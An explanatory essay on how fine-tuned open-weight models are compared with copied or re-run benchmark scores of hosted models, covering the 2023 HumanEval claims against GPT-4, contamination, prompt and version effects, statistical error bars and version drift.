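# Comparing fine-tuned open models with published scores of proprietary models

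## How a fine-tuned model comes to be compared with a published score

Developers of language models often claim that an open model, after some extra training, matches or beats a well-known commercial one. They usually support the claim with a pair of test scores, and in many cases they measured only one of the two.

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, including computer code. Its weights, often billions of numbers, store what it has learned. A hosted model is a proprietary model whose weights the provider keeps private. The provider runs the model on its own computers, and outsiders can use it only by sending text and receiving answers through the provider's interface. Researchers usually do this through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send the questions and collect the answers. With an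 open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can download the weights, run the model and train it further.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a task or domain, such as programming exercises with solutions. It takes a small fraction of the computing power that the original training took, so small companies and university groups can afford it. The base model is the open-weight model before the fine-tuning under study.

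Developers check whether fine-tuning worked by testing the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. A score means little alone, so they compare it with the score of another model or method, called a baseline. The base model is a natural choice, since the difference shows what the fine-tuning added. Comparing against a famous hosted model draws more attention, because readers know that model and may be paying for it.

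Developers can get a re-run score for the hosted model by putting the questions to it themselves, under their own set-up, or a copied score by taking the number from an earlier paper, a company report or a leaderboard. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-weight models, gives re-run scores for five closed models, tested through their providers' APIs on finding issues in papers.

### What lies behind one score

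HumanEval is a set of 164 Python coding problems that researchers at OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem gives the start of a function and a short description of what the function must do. The model writes the rest, and software runs the result against test cases. *Data Leakage in WizardCoder* (Hanchung Lee, 2023) reproduces one problem, in which the function must return the distinct elements of a list in sorted order. The usual score, pass@1, is the percentage of problems a model solves in one attempt.

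Such a score depends on more than the name of the model. At least seven things go into it:

- The model version. Providers release several versions under one product name, and a model can behave differently before and after the last stages of its training.
- The prompt, meaning the text that reaches the model. Phind, an AI programming start-up, sent its models the bare HumanEval problem. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, put an instruction in front of it: "Create a Python script for this problem".
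- Worked examples in the prompt. For the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used no examples on HumanEval, five on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 25 on a set of school science questions.
- Sampling settings, the options that govern how the software draws output from the model. They include temperature (how far chance enters into the choice of each next word), a limit on length and, in newer models, the reasoning effort. Luo and colleagues got 73.2% from their larger model when it always took the likeliest next word, and 71.5% when they averaged 200 attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.2.
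- The harness, the software that feeds the questions to the model, extracts its answers and scores them. Phind's script cut off each answer at the first pair of blank lines, so nothing after that point counted.
- The test items. Luo and colleagues noticed that their score for an open-weight model called StarCoder, on a coding test called MBPP, differed from the published one. They learned through a personal contact that StarCoder's developers had used a cleaned version with 397 problems, where the original has 500.
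- The scoring rule. A stricter version of HumanEval, called HumanEval+, raises the average number of test cases per problem from 9.6 to 774.8, and the model that scored 73.2% falls to 64.6%. A change of rule can also reverse a ranking. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), open-weight models led closed ones on one part of a cybersecurity benchmark, with medians of 0.63 and 0.43. Under the authors' own metric they trailed, 0.63 to 0.70.

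The version of a hosted model needs particular care because the provider decides what a name refers to. A snapshot is a dated version that the provider says stays fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, the GPT-4 of 13 June 2023. An alias is a general name that the provider can point at a newer version. For example, the alias gpt-3.5-turbo referred to a June snapshot in November 2023 and was due to switch to a November one on 11 December, according to OpenAI documentation quoted by a user of the company's forum in *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023). If a paper names only "gpt-3.5-turbo", readers have to guess the snapshot from the date.

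Aliases are still in use. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the model behind the name chat-latest on 24 November 2026 and will keep updating it regularly. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is also an alias, but starting with the 4.6 generation, Anthropic ties every name to one fixed snapshot, even if the name has no date. Version drift is a change over time in the behaviour of a hosted model under the same name.

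### Why authors copy scores

Cost is one reason to use a published score, though how much it matters depends on the test. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released in September 2026. At 500 tokens per answer, one pass over HumanEval would cost less than a dollar, and 200 attempts per problem would cost about $160. A test in which the model writes a million tokens on each of 500 tasks would cost $5,000 in output alone for a single baseline.

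Researchers cannot rerun a proprietary model at any price once its provider has withdrawn it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date of gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. OpenAI will shut down the snapshots gpt-5-2025-08-07 and o3-2025-04-16 on 11 December 2026, six months after it gave notice. Other models were never open to the public. Luo and colleagues copied the scores of Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's AlphaCode from earlier papers, while they ran Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude through APIs. Providers can also remove settings. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, so nobody can repeat an old test on it at a temperature of 0.2.

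Peer reviewers add a different pressure, because they tend to ask how a new model compares with the best-known systems. Researchers often have little time to reply, and they can answer immediately by citing a published score.

### GPT-4 and the CodeLlama models in August 2023

Meta released CodeLlama, a family of open-weight models for programming, on 24 August 2023. A day later, Phind announced its own versions in *Beating GPT-4 on HumanEval with a fine-tuned CodeLlama-34B*. Phind fine-tuned two of the 34-billion-weight models on about 80,000 programming problems and solutions, which took three hours on 32 graphics processors. The fine-tuned models scored 67.6% and 69.5% on HumanEval, against 48.8% and 53.7% for their base models. Phind compared these scores with 67% for GPT-4, which it copied from OpenAI's March 2023 technical report. The news site The Decoder reported the result under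 the headline *Fine-tuned Meta Code Llama outperforms GPT-4 in key benchmark*.

On 26 August the WizardLM team, which included Microsoft researchers, released WizardCoder-34B, another fine-tuned CodeLlama, with a score of 73.2%. On its web page, *WizardCoder*, the team reported that the model surpassed the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which had scored 67.0%. In a note with the release, WizardLM (2023) explained that the 67.0% came from OpenAI's report, and that its own test of GPT-4 through the API on 26 August had given 82.0%. ChatGPT-3.5 also had two scores, 48.1% in OpenAI's report and 72.5% in WizardLM's test. The team used OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 and its own for ChatGPT-3.5 when it listed the models that WizardCoder had beaten.

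Two further figures for GPT-4 came into use. Lee cited tests by Owen Colegrove, who had put several models through one framework and got 84.1% for the snapshot gpt-4-0613. Luo and colleagues, the WizardLM members who wrote the WizardCoder paper, also used a figure of 88.4% from the leaderboard of EvalPlus, the project behind HumanEval+. The verdict on the fine-tuned models depends on the row:

| GPT-4 on HumanEval | Origin of the figure | Phind's better model (69.5%) | WizardCoder-34B (73.2%) |
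|---|---|---|---|
| 67.0% | OpenAI's report, March 2023 | 2.5 points ahead | 6.2 points ahead |
| 82.0% | WizardLM's test through the API, August 2023 | 12.5 points behind | 8.8 points behind |
| 84.1% | Colegrove's test of gpt-4-0613 | 14.6 points behind | 10.9 points behind |
| 88.4% | EvalPlus leaderboard | 18.9 points behind | 15.2 points behind |

In one table of the WizardCoder paper, the model scores higher than GPT-4, at 71.5% to 67.0%, but in the conclusion Luo and colleagues write that it "still falls significantly behind" GPT-4.

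Phind knew that others had reported higher figures for GPT-4 but set them aside because it saw no concrete evidence that GPT-4 had become better at coding since March. It also said the higher figures lacked the contamination analysis behind the official figure. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, which can allow the model to answer from memory instead of solving the problems.

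The point about contamination is fair but limited. OpenAI had searched GPT-4's training data for HumanEval questions, found overlap for 25% of them, and reported a score of 65.58% on the rest, less than two points below the full score of 67%. Contamination could explain the rise from 67% to 82% only if the August version of GPT-4 had been trained on many more of the questions than the March version, and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had.

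OpenAI measured its HumanEval score on GPT-4 after the model's first, general training but before reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage that trains a model to respond as users want. Customers used GPT-4 after that stage, so the March and August scores belong to different models even if OpenAI changed nothing in between. It is hard to tell how much this mattered for coding. On multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI found almost no difference, with GPT-4 averaging 73.7% before that stage and 74.0% after it. OpenAI warned, however, that free-form answers are difficult to compare fairly, and HumanEval solutions are free-form answers. The prompt may also account for part of the 15-point gap, and the two total scores aren't enough to work out how much each cause contributed.

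WizardCoder's scores give a rough idea of how much the test set-up alone can change a result, because its weights were the same in every test. It scored 73.2% and 71.5% in its developers' tests and 69.5% in Colegrove's. This 3.7-point spread is larger than the lead of Phind's better model over the copied GPT-4 score.

Contamination could also have raised the scores of the fine-tuned models. Phind checked its training data with OpenAI's method, which takes three random 50-character strings from each test question and looks for exact matches, and found none. OpenAI had already acknowledged that this check can miss a question whose wording differs slightly. In November 2023, the research group LMSYS reported in *Catch me if you can!* that it had trained a model with 13 billion weights on paraphrased and translated test questions. The model reached GPT-4's level on HumanEval and two other benchmarks,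 and OpenAI's method detected no contamination. Phind's check therefore could not rule out such questions in its training data.

Lee had a different objection to WizardCoder. He argued that its developers had tested each round of new training data on HumanEval and stopped when the score peaked, thereby using the benchmark to guide training. In the conference version of their paper, Luo and colleagues say that they used a separate set of problems to decide when to stop, and that they removed training examples too similar to the test questions.

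Colegrove's figures are the closest of these to a like-for-like comparison, because he ran both models through one framework. The June snapshot of GPT-4 scored 84.1% and WizardCoder scored 69.5%. On that evidence, WizardCoder had beaten a score that OpenAI published in March 2023 but was still well short of the GPT-4 that customers could use that August. Copied scores remain common. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models from 2020 to 2026 and found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and that only 8 re-ran the rival models under one set-up.

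## What a copied score can and cannot establish

People quoted HumanEval scores for GPT-4 ranging from 67.0% to 88.4%, and the fine-tuned CodeLlama models beat only the lowest. Each score could be a correct record of some test. The right score to compare a new model against depends on what the comparison is meant to find out.

### Four questions, and what is fair for each

Researchers who compare a fine-tuned model with a hosted one may be asking any of four questions: which system is better as people normally use it, which is better when each has its best setup, whether the fine-tuning helped, and which does better at the same cost. A test can be fair for one of these questions and unfair for another.

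A comparison for normal use would obviously give both systems the same plain prompt and default settings, but a single wording can happen to suit one model. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers presenting a new model report its average score over many wordings of the same instruction. Someone building a single application can instead pick the best wording for each model and compare the top scores, after checking the chosen prompts on fresh questions. The two measures can differ widely. On a rhyming task, two of the 16 models tested in the paper tied for first place at 74% with their best wordings, but averaged only 17% and 15%.

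If each model should run under its best set-up, a fair comparison can mean one that puts equal effort into tuning each model. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, warns against comparing an optimised model with one left at its default settings, and advises implementing every model afresh and tuning each to the same degree. A different standard is to use the best known set-up for each model. A provider may have spent months finding good prompts for its own model, and a research group that spends a week on each model may never match the provider's result. A copied score can record expert use of the hosted model that outsiders cannot reproduce, but this is only an advantage if the test questions and the marking were the same.

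Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model, on the same questions and with the same prompt, is enough to show whether fine-tuning helped. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) followed this logic when they compared training a model on a small set of examples with placing the examples in its prompt. Earlier studies had used models of different sizes for the two methods. Mosbach and colleagues controlled for the model, its size and the number of examples, and found that fine-tuned models could generalise well to material unlike their training examples. For Phind's two models, the relevant figures are the gains of 18.8 and 15.8 points over their base models, which can be calculated without GPT-4's score.

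If one model has been trained on thousands of exercises like those in the test and the other has not, the gap between their scores reflects that training as well as the model. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured this effect on 56 base models. With the same amount of training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific data, both gaps shrank to about half a point. They concluded that most of the newer models' lead came from more training on such tasks, and that a fair comparison requires giving every model the same task-specific fine-tuning.

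Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured performance out of the box and potential after equal fine-tuning separately. Ranking models by potential raised average agreement between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. However, according to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), different training sets for reasoning can give the same base model substantially different scores, so the choice of training set can affect which model ranks higher. Outsiders also cannot fine-tune a hosted model unless its provider offers that as a service. A fine-tuned open model that beats an untuned hosted one may well be the better tool for the task, but the result does not show that it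 is the better model to start from.

Cost matters because developers can raise accuracy by paying for extra attempts. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-tested three elaborate systems that write, test and repair code for HumanEval. They also tried simply calling GPT-4 up to five times, with a slightly higher temperature each time, until the code passed the example tests in the problem. This was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate systems, and one of the three cost more than 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that companies choosing a product compare actual prices, but they find prices less suitable for scientific work because prices fall over time and large providers can charge less. A buyer who relies on an old copied score therefore has to check that the model is still on sale and find its current price.

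### What the gap between two scores contains

Once the authors have settled on a question, there is a true gap that answers it, such as the difference between two named systems over all questions of a certain kind. The gap that they observe has other things mixed into it:

observed gap = true gap + version + prompt and settings + test items + scoring + chance

Each added term is the number of points by which it raises or lowers the fine-tuned model's lead. The version term is positive, for example, if the old score came from a weaker version of the hosted model than the one in the claim. The scoring term is positive if the old harness rejected correct answers that the new one accepts. The terms can cancel each other, so a small observed gap doesn't prove that they are small.

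Researchers who copy a score know exactly how they tested their own model, but they know only what the earlier source reported about the other. If that source gives a model alias without a date, the version is uncertain. The prompt is often missing too. Mizrahi and colleagues list the reports on GPT-4, Gemini, PaLM and LLaMA among those that omit the wording of their instructions. The source may name the benchmark without stating which edition of the questions its authors used or how they extracted the answers. Of these sources of uncertainty, chance variation is the only one whose size a reader can estimate from the published score, and only if the number of questions is known.

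A re-run removes the item and scoring terms, because both models answer the same questions and are scored by the same software. It also reduces the prompt term, though not to zero. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats a score as a sum of effects, including one for the prompt, one for the model, and one for how well that prompt suits that model. If both models get the same prompt, its general effect cancels out of the gap between their scores, but the difference in how well it suits each model remains. If the copied score comes from another prompt, both parts stay in the gap.

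### How large a gap chance can produce

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a benchmark where each answer is right or wrong, with n questions and a share p of correct answers, it is

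SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of the time, the score over all possible questions lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. When two models' scores come from separate tests, the standard error of the gap between them combines both errors:

SE of the gap (unpaired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 72% on 500 questions, and the copied score for a hosted model on the same 500 is 69%. The standard errors are 2.0 and 2.1 points, and the standard error of the gap is 2.9. The 95% interval for the gap runs from a 2.7-point deficit for the fine-tuned model to an 8.7-point lead. The 3-point lead could therefore easily be due to chance, even if everything else about the two tests was identical.

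HumanEval has only 164 problems, so chance affects its scores more. Phind's better model led the copied GPT-4 score by 2.5 points, and the standard error of that gap is about 5 points. WizardCoder's lead of 6.2 points could also be due to chance. Colegrove's gap of 14.6 points in the other direction is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance is also unlikely to explain the 15-point difference between OpenAI's and WizardLM's scores for GPT-4, so something about the model or the test set-up must have differed.

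Authors who have both models' answers to each question can do better with a paired comparison. Some questions are hard for nearly every model and some are easy for nearly every model. Comparing the models question by question removes most of this shared difficulty from the error. If the fine-tuned model alone is right on w questions, and the hosted model alone is right on l, the gap is (w − l)/n and its standard error is

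SE of the gap (paired) = √([(w + l)/n − ((w − l)/n)²]/n)

In the example, suppose the fine-tuned model wins 35 questions and loses 20, and the two models are both right or both wrong on the other 445. The gap is still 3 points, but the standard error falls to 1.5 points, and the interval just excludes zero. An exact sign test, which treats the 55 decided questions as tosses of a fair coin, gives a 5.8% chance of a split at least this uneven, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

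The example is also favourable because the models disagree on so few questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error is usually about as large as the error of a single model's score. For a score of 70% on 500 questions, that is about 2 points. The models would then disagree on about 105 questions, with the fine-tuned model right on perhaps 60 and the hosted model on 45, and the 3-point lead would not be statistically significant. The table shows these cases and one in which the hosted model's prompt is unknown.

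| Evidence for a 3-point lead on 500 questions | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two totals | 2.9 points | −2.7 to +8.7 |
| Answers to each question, 35 won and 20 lost | 1.5 points | +0.1 to +5.9 |
| Answers to each question, 60 won and 45 lost | 2.0 points | −1.0 to +7.0 |
| Two totals, plus an unknown prompt effect with a standard deviation of 3 points | 4.2 points | −5.2 to +11.2 |

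The last row combines the two sources of error as before, giving √(2.9² + 3²), or about 4.2. The 3-point spread is a modest assumption. Messing estimates that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differences in how well a harness suits a model add a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

All of these figures depend on the questions being independent, and in many benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error of one model's score on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Miller also calculated that, under fairly typical assumptions, a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a true 3-point gap 80% of the time, and many well-known benchmarks have fewer questions than that.

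A copied total can still be useful. As Miller points out, an analyst can test the difference between two scores reported by different groups, even if the groups used different random samples of questions. Suppose that a fine-tuned model scores 80% on 1,000 questions and a hosted model's copied score is 70%. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. The analyst then has to argue that the other differences between the two evaluations do not add up to 10 points. Sometimes this is possible because the analyst knows which model the mismatch favored. If the hosted model took a majority vote over many attempts and the fine-tuned model had one attempt per question, the fine-tuned model's lead would most likely widen under equal conditions.

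### Why more data does not repair a mismatched set-up

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so authors often run a test several times and report the average. Miller splits the variance of a score into one part from the choice of questions and another from the variation in a model's answers to a given question. Averaging over K answers per question divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

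Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers vary less, but it does not necessarily reduce the uncertainty in the score. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test in which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 1, the variance per question is 1/12 from the choice of questions and 1/6 from the model's answers, or 1/4 in total. At zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so the second part disappears, but the first rises to 1/4. The total for a single run is the same, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend zero temperature with a fixed random seed. With those settings, three repeats were usually enough to predict the next average to within a narrow range. Their interval describes repeats of the test on the same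 questions and, unlike Miller's, leaves out the effect of choosing other questions.

A mismatched prompt shifts every run in the same direction, so averaging more runs does not remove the shift. If an old prompt lowered the hosted model's score by 4 points, the average of a hundred runs with that prompt will still be about 4 points too low. Adding questions does not solve the problem either. Using 5,000 questions instead of 500 reduces the unpaired error in the example from 2.9 to 0.9 points, but with the unknown prompt effect included, the error is still 3.1. Even with unlimited questions it would be 3 points, and the fine-tuned model would need a lead of about 6 points to pass the 95% threshold.

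Messing shows how this can make the usual confidence intervals misleading. The test used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better, but replaced the voters with language models as judges. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompts. With 100 matches, intervals calculated from one judge and one prompt contained the target about as often as they should. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78% of the time instead of the nominal 95%, because they had narrowed around the value for that one judge and prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also finds that collecting more test items reduces sampling error but not the disagreement between judges. A copied score from one judge therefore reflects that judge's biases, however large the benchmark was.

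Published error bars may cover less than readers expect. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, the intervals reflect only variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and for differences between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Overlap is only a rough guide, since two models can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap. Messing advises readers to treat an interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

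Even the last row of the table may overstate what a copied score can establish. Adding a spread of 3 points to the error makes sense if the unknown prompt effect is equally likely to favour either model. But authors usually spend more time on prompts for their own model than earlier authors spent on prompts for their baselines. In that case, the most likely gap is smaller than the observed 3 points, and a wider interval around the observed gap is still centred too high. Finding out by how much requires access to the hosted model to test it under other prompts.

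### What hosted models prevent researchers from concluding

Re-running a hosted model deals with many of these problems, but researchers still do not control the system they test. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three obstacles to drawing scientific conclusions from such a system.

The versioning problem is that a result obtained today may not apply to a model with the same name tomorrow, because the provider can change or withdraw the model, or alter the hardware and software that run it. The credit assignment problem is that users test a whole product, which may include hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools besides the language model, so outsiders cannot tell which part produced a good result. The information restriction problem is that the provider returns little besides text.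 Researchers who have the weights can see the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and examine its internal calculations. Some benchmarks need this access. To test a model on grammar, for example, researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and a slightly altered, incorrect one. Asking a hosted model which sentence is correct is a different task, and it tends to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

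Michaelov and colleagues then work out which aims each obstacle blocks:

| Aim of the research | Is a hosted model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only with a remedy for versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only with remedies for versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
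| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only with remedies for all three problems | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | No | Sometimes |

The entry for comparing models is stricter than many comparisons of fine-tuned models require. Michaelov and colleagues accept that, if the versioning problem were solved, researchers could compare hosted models as complete commercial products, as long as they drew no conclusions about why one did better. Such a comparison would be enough to find out which system gives better answers in normal use, but not to support a claim that a new training method produces a better language model than OpenAI's methods do, because the hosted product's score may depend on components unrelated to training. Information restriction is also less of an obstacle to an ordinary benchmark comparison, where the harness needs only the text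 of each answer.

Versioning is harder to dismiss. Michaelov and colleagues want providers to let users choose an exact version, keep it available for a reasonable period, and assure them that it stays the same. They know of no provider that does all three. Dated snapshots partly meet the first condition, but providers still withdraw them, and outsiders have to trust that nothing has changed.

Researchers could prepare for the withdrawal of a proprietary model by running a named snapshot on known dates and saving every prompt, setting and answer. This record, unlike a copied total score, would let another group make a paired comparison after the snapshot is gone, by giving its own fine-tuned model the same prompts and marking both sets of answers with the same software. It would also let them mark the old answers again if someone found an error in the marking rule.

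Such an archive supports the claim that the new model did better on these questions than this snapshot did on those dates. This claim is sound by the standards of Michaelov and colleagues, who hold that findings reliably apply to the "specific executions" that researchers tested. They also allow a hosted model's result to serve as an upper baseline for more open models, even if it is unstable. The date matters less than it would for a claim about the hosted model in general, because the claim doesn't assume that the hosted model still behaves the same way.

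The archive cannot be used, though, to find out how the snapshot would have done with a better prompt or on new questions, so readers cannot correct for an unfair prompt. The snapshot's name may not fully identify the system either. Blackwell and colleagues put the same 100 questions about compass directions to GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's interface and 90 times through OpenAI's. Both companies' documentation appeared to describe the same model version, but the average scores were 83.3% and 84.0%. The difference is small, yet larger than chance would readily explain. It may be due to the different message formats the two interfaces used.

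A dated archive therefore solves the versioning problem for claims about what a system did, but not for claims about what it does now or will do next. With open weights, researchers can also run the same model again with new prompts and questions. They still need to keep a copy and record the software and hardware, since open-weight models can disappear from the internet or behave differently on another set-up. For someone deciding today between a fine-tuned model and a hosted product, even a perfect archive of last year's product is indirect evidence, and its value depends on how much the product has changed since.

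## How much hosted models change over time

Researchers can look for change in a hosted model by comparing its successive versions, or by sending the same questions to the same model name on two dates. Only the second method can reveal version drift, which occurs when a provider changes the model without changing its name.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known evidence, from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), concerns named versions. The study tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, including two kinds of mathematics problem, programming, medical exam questions and visual puzzles. It used a temperature of 0.1 to keep randomness in the answers low.

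In one task, the models had to classify 500 primes and 500 composite numbers as prime or composite. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The March version of GPT-4 usually wrote out a procedure in which it checked whether the number was even, found its square root, listed the primes below that root and tested each one. Its answers averaged 638 characters. The June version did not follow the instruction and replied with only a yes or no, averaging 4 characters, and the reply was nearly always no. It called 499 of the 500 composites composite, but also 488 of the 500 primes, so it did about as well as always answering "composite". GPT-3.5 reasoned before answering in June, but in March it had tended to answer "No" first, and the marking software counted that answer even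 if the reasoning that followed reached the right one.

Chen and colleagues also ran the questions without the instruction to think step by step:

| Model and snapshot | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 84.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 51.1% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 76.2% | 60.4% |

A researcher using only the shorter prompt would have reported that GPT-4 lost about 9 points between the two snapshots, not 33. Most of the 33-point drop came from a change in how the model responded to one instruction.

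The pattern was similar on a second mathematics task, counting "happy numbers" (numbers that reach 1 when the squares of their digits are added up repeatedly). GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its average answer shrank from 2,164 characters to 10. However, GPT-4 did better in June on questions that required combining several facts. Chen and colleagues chose the tasks to show that large changes can happen, so their figures are a poor estimate of the typical change. They mention an earlier project, ChatLog, that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found that most shifts on common benchmarks were below 5%. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

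Run-to-run variation is too small to explain the results. Between March and June, GPT-4's final answer changed on 67.6% of the happy-number questions. When Chen and colleagues put questions to the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan criticizes Chen and colleagues' study and later similar ones for not reporting how small a change they could have detected, which makes a finding of "no change" hard to interpret.

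In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to how people read the study. They distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its abilities in the long first stage of training, which is too expensive to repeat. Its behaviour depends heavily on later fine-tuning, which providers do regularly. A lower score may therefore mean that the model still has an ability but no longer shows it when given the old prompt.

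They also found a flaw in the test. All the numbers in the first version of the study were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. They thought all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and differed in which answer they tended to guess. The programming result had a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues had checked whether the model's output would run without editing, and the June version often failed because it added text around the code.

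The March version still scored 84.0% in the revised study, which included 500 composites. This result may differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's because the two groups used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even and about 95% have a factor below 30. A model that calls a number prime unless it finds a small factor would do well on Chen and colleagues' composites and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's. If that is what the March version did, it had some skill, though much less than its written procedure suggested.

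Who is right makes little difference when a score is copied as a baseline. A fine-tuned open model that scored 70% on the 1,000 questions would trail the March GPT-4 by 14 points and lead the June GPT-4 by 19. If GPT-4 lost the ability, the March score is for a system that users of the June version did not have. If it kept the ability, a different prompt might have brought the June score back up, but nobody can work out that score from the March one.

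Both snapshots had their own names and customers could choose between them, so the study is not evidence of a hidden change, though later papers sometimes cite it as such. For example, *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites the study's finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, and says this happened without any change of version.

### Newer versions and moving names

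*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean the distance between a model's answer and one approved by experts. It does not measure whether any model changed over time. In the study, 47 people rated ten models' answers to 62 questions against the expert-approved answers, and drift ranged from 47.0% to 80.5%.

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (November 2026), Guo compared model versions and tested whether the prompt could account for the difference. Twenty models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before it had made its decisions. Each model filled in the official review form and gave a rating from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept. On the main sample of 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, voted to accept 82% of those it reviewed, while Opus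 5.5, released in September, voted to accept 12%. Of the 22 papers with usable reviews from both, 15 moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. Human reviewers gave the same papers an accepting rating 31% of the time.

Guo then removed a sentence telling the model not to inflate or deflate scores, replaced it with a stated acceptance rate of 30%, and separately swapped Claude Code's lengthy standing instructions for a single line.

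| Set-up | Opus 4.6 votes to accept | Opus 5.5 votes to accept | Gap on papers both reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 82% | 12% | 68 points |
| Without the sentence on inflating scores | 95% | 21% | 74 points |
| Acceptance rate of 30% stated | 92% | 12% | 79 points |
| One-line standing instructions | 57% | 12% | 43 points |

These changes moved a single version by at most 25 points, while the gap between the versions never fell below 43. Running each version a second time under the main prompt moved only one paper across the acceptance threshold. Part of the difference came from what the two versions wrote about the papers. Guo removed all scores from the critiques and had a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rate them twice. It put 35% of Opus 4.6's critiques on the accepting side in one rating and 38% in the other, but only 1% of Opus 5.5's.

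Some product lines changed less. OpenAI's models accepted between 0% and 29% of papers in every generation, and the acceptance share changed by 12 points or less in five of the eleven transitions between consecutive generations that Guo examined. The models' rankings of papers also changed less than their verdicts. On another 57 papers, the rankings by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.73, even though their acceptance shares differed by 44 points.

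A review is a judgement, so we cannot use these figures to estimate how much a score on a programming or mathematics test would change between versions. They are more relevant to benchmarks on which a language model marks the answers, because a new version of the judge can change every score at once. They also show that "Claude Opus" is a vague name for a baseline, since Anthropic released five versions of it between February and September 2026.

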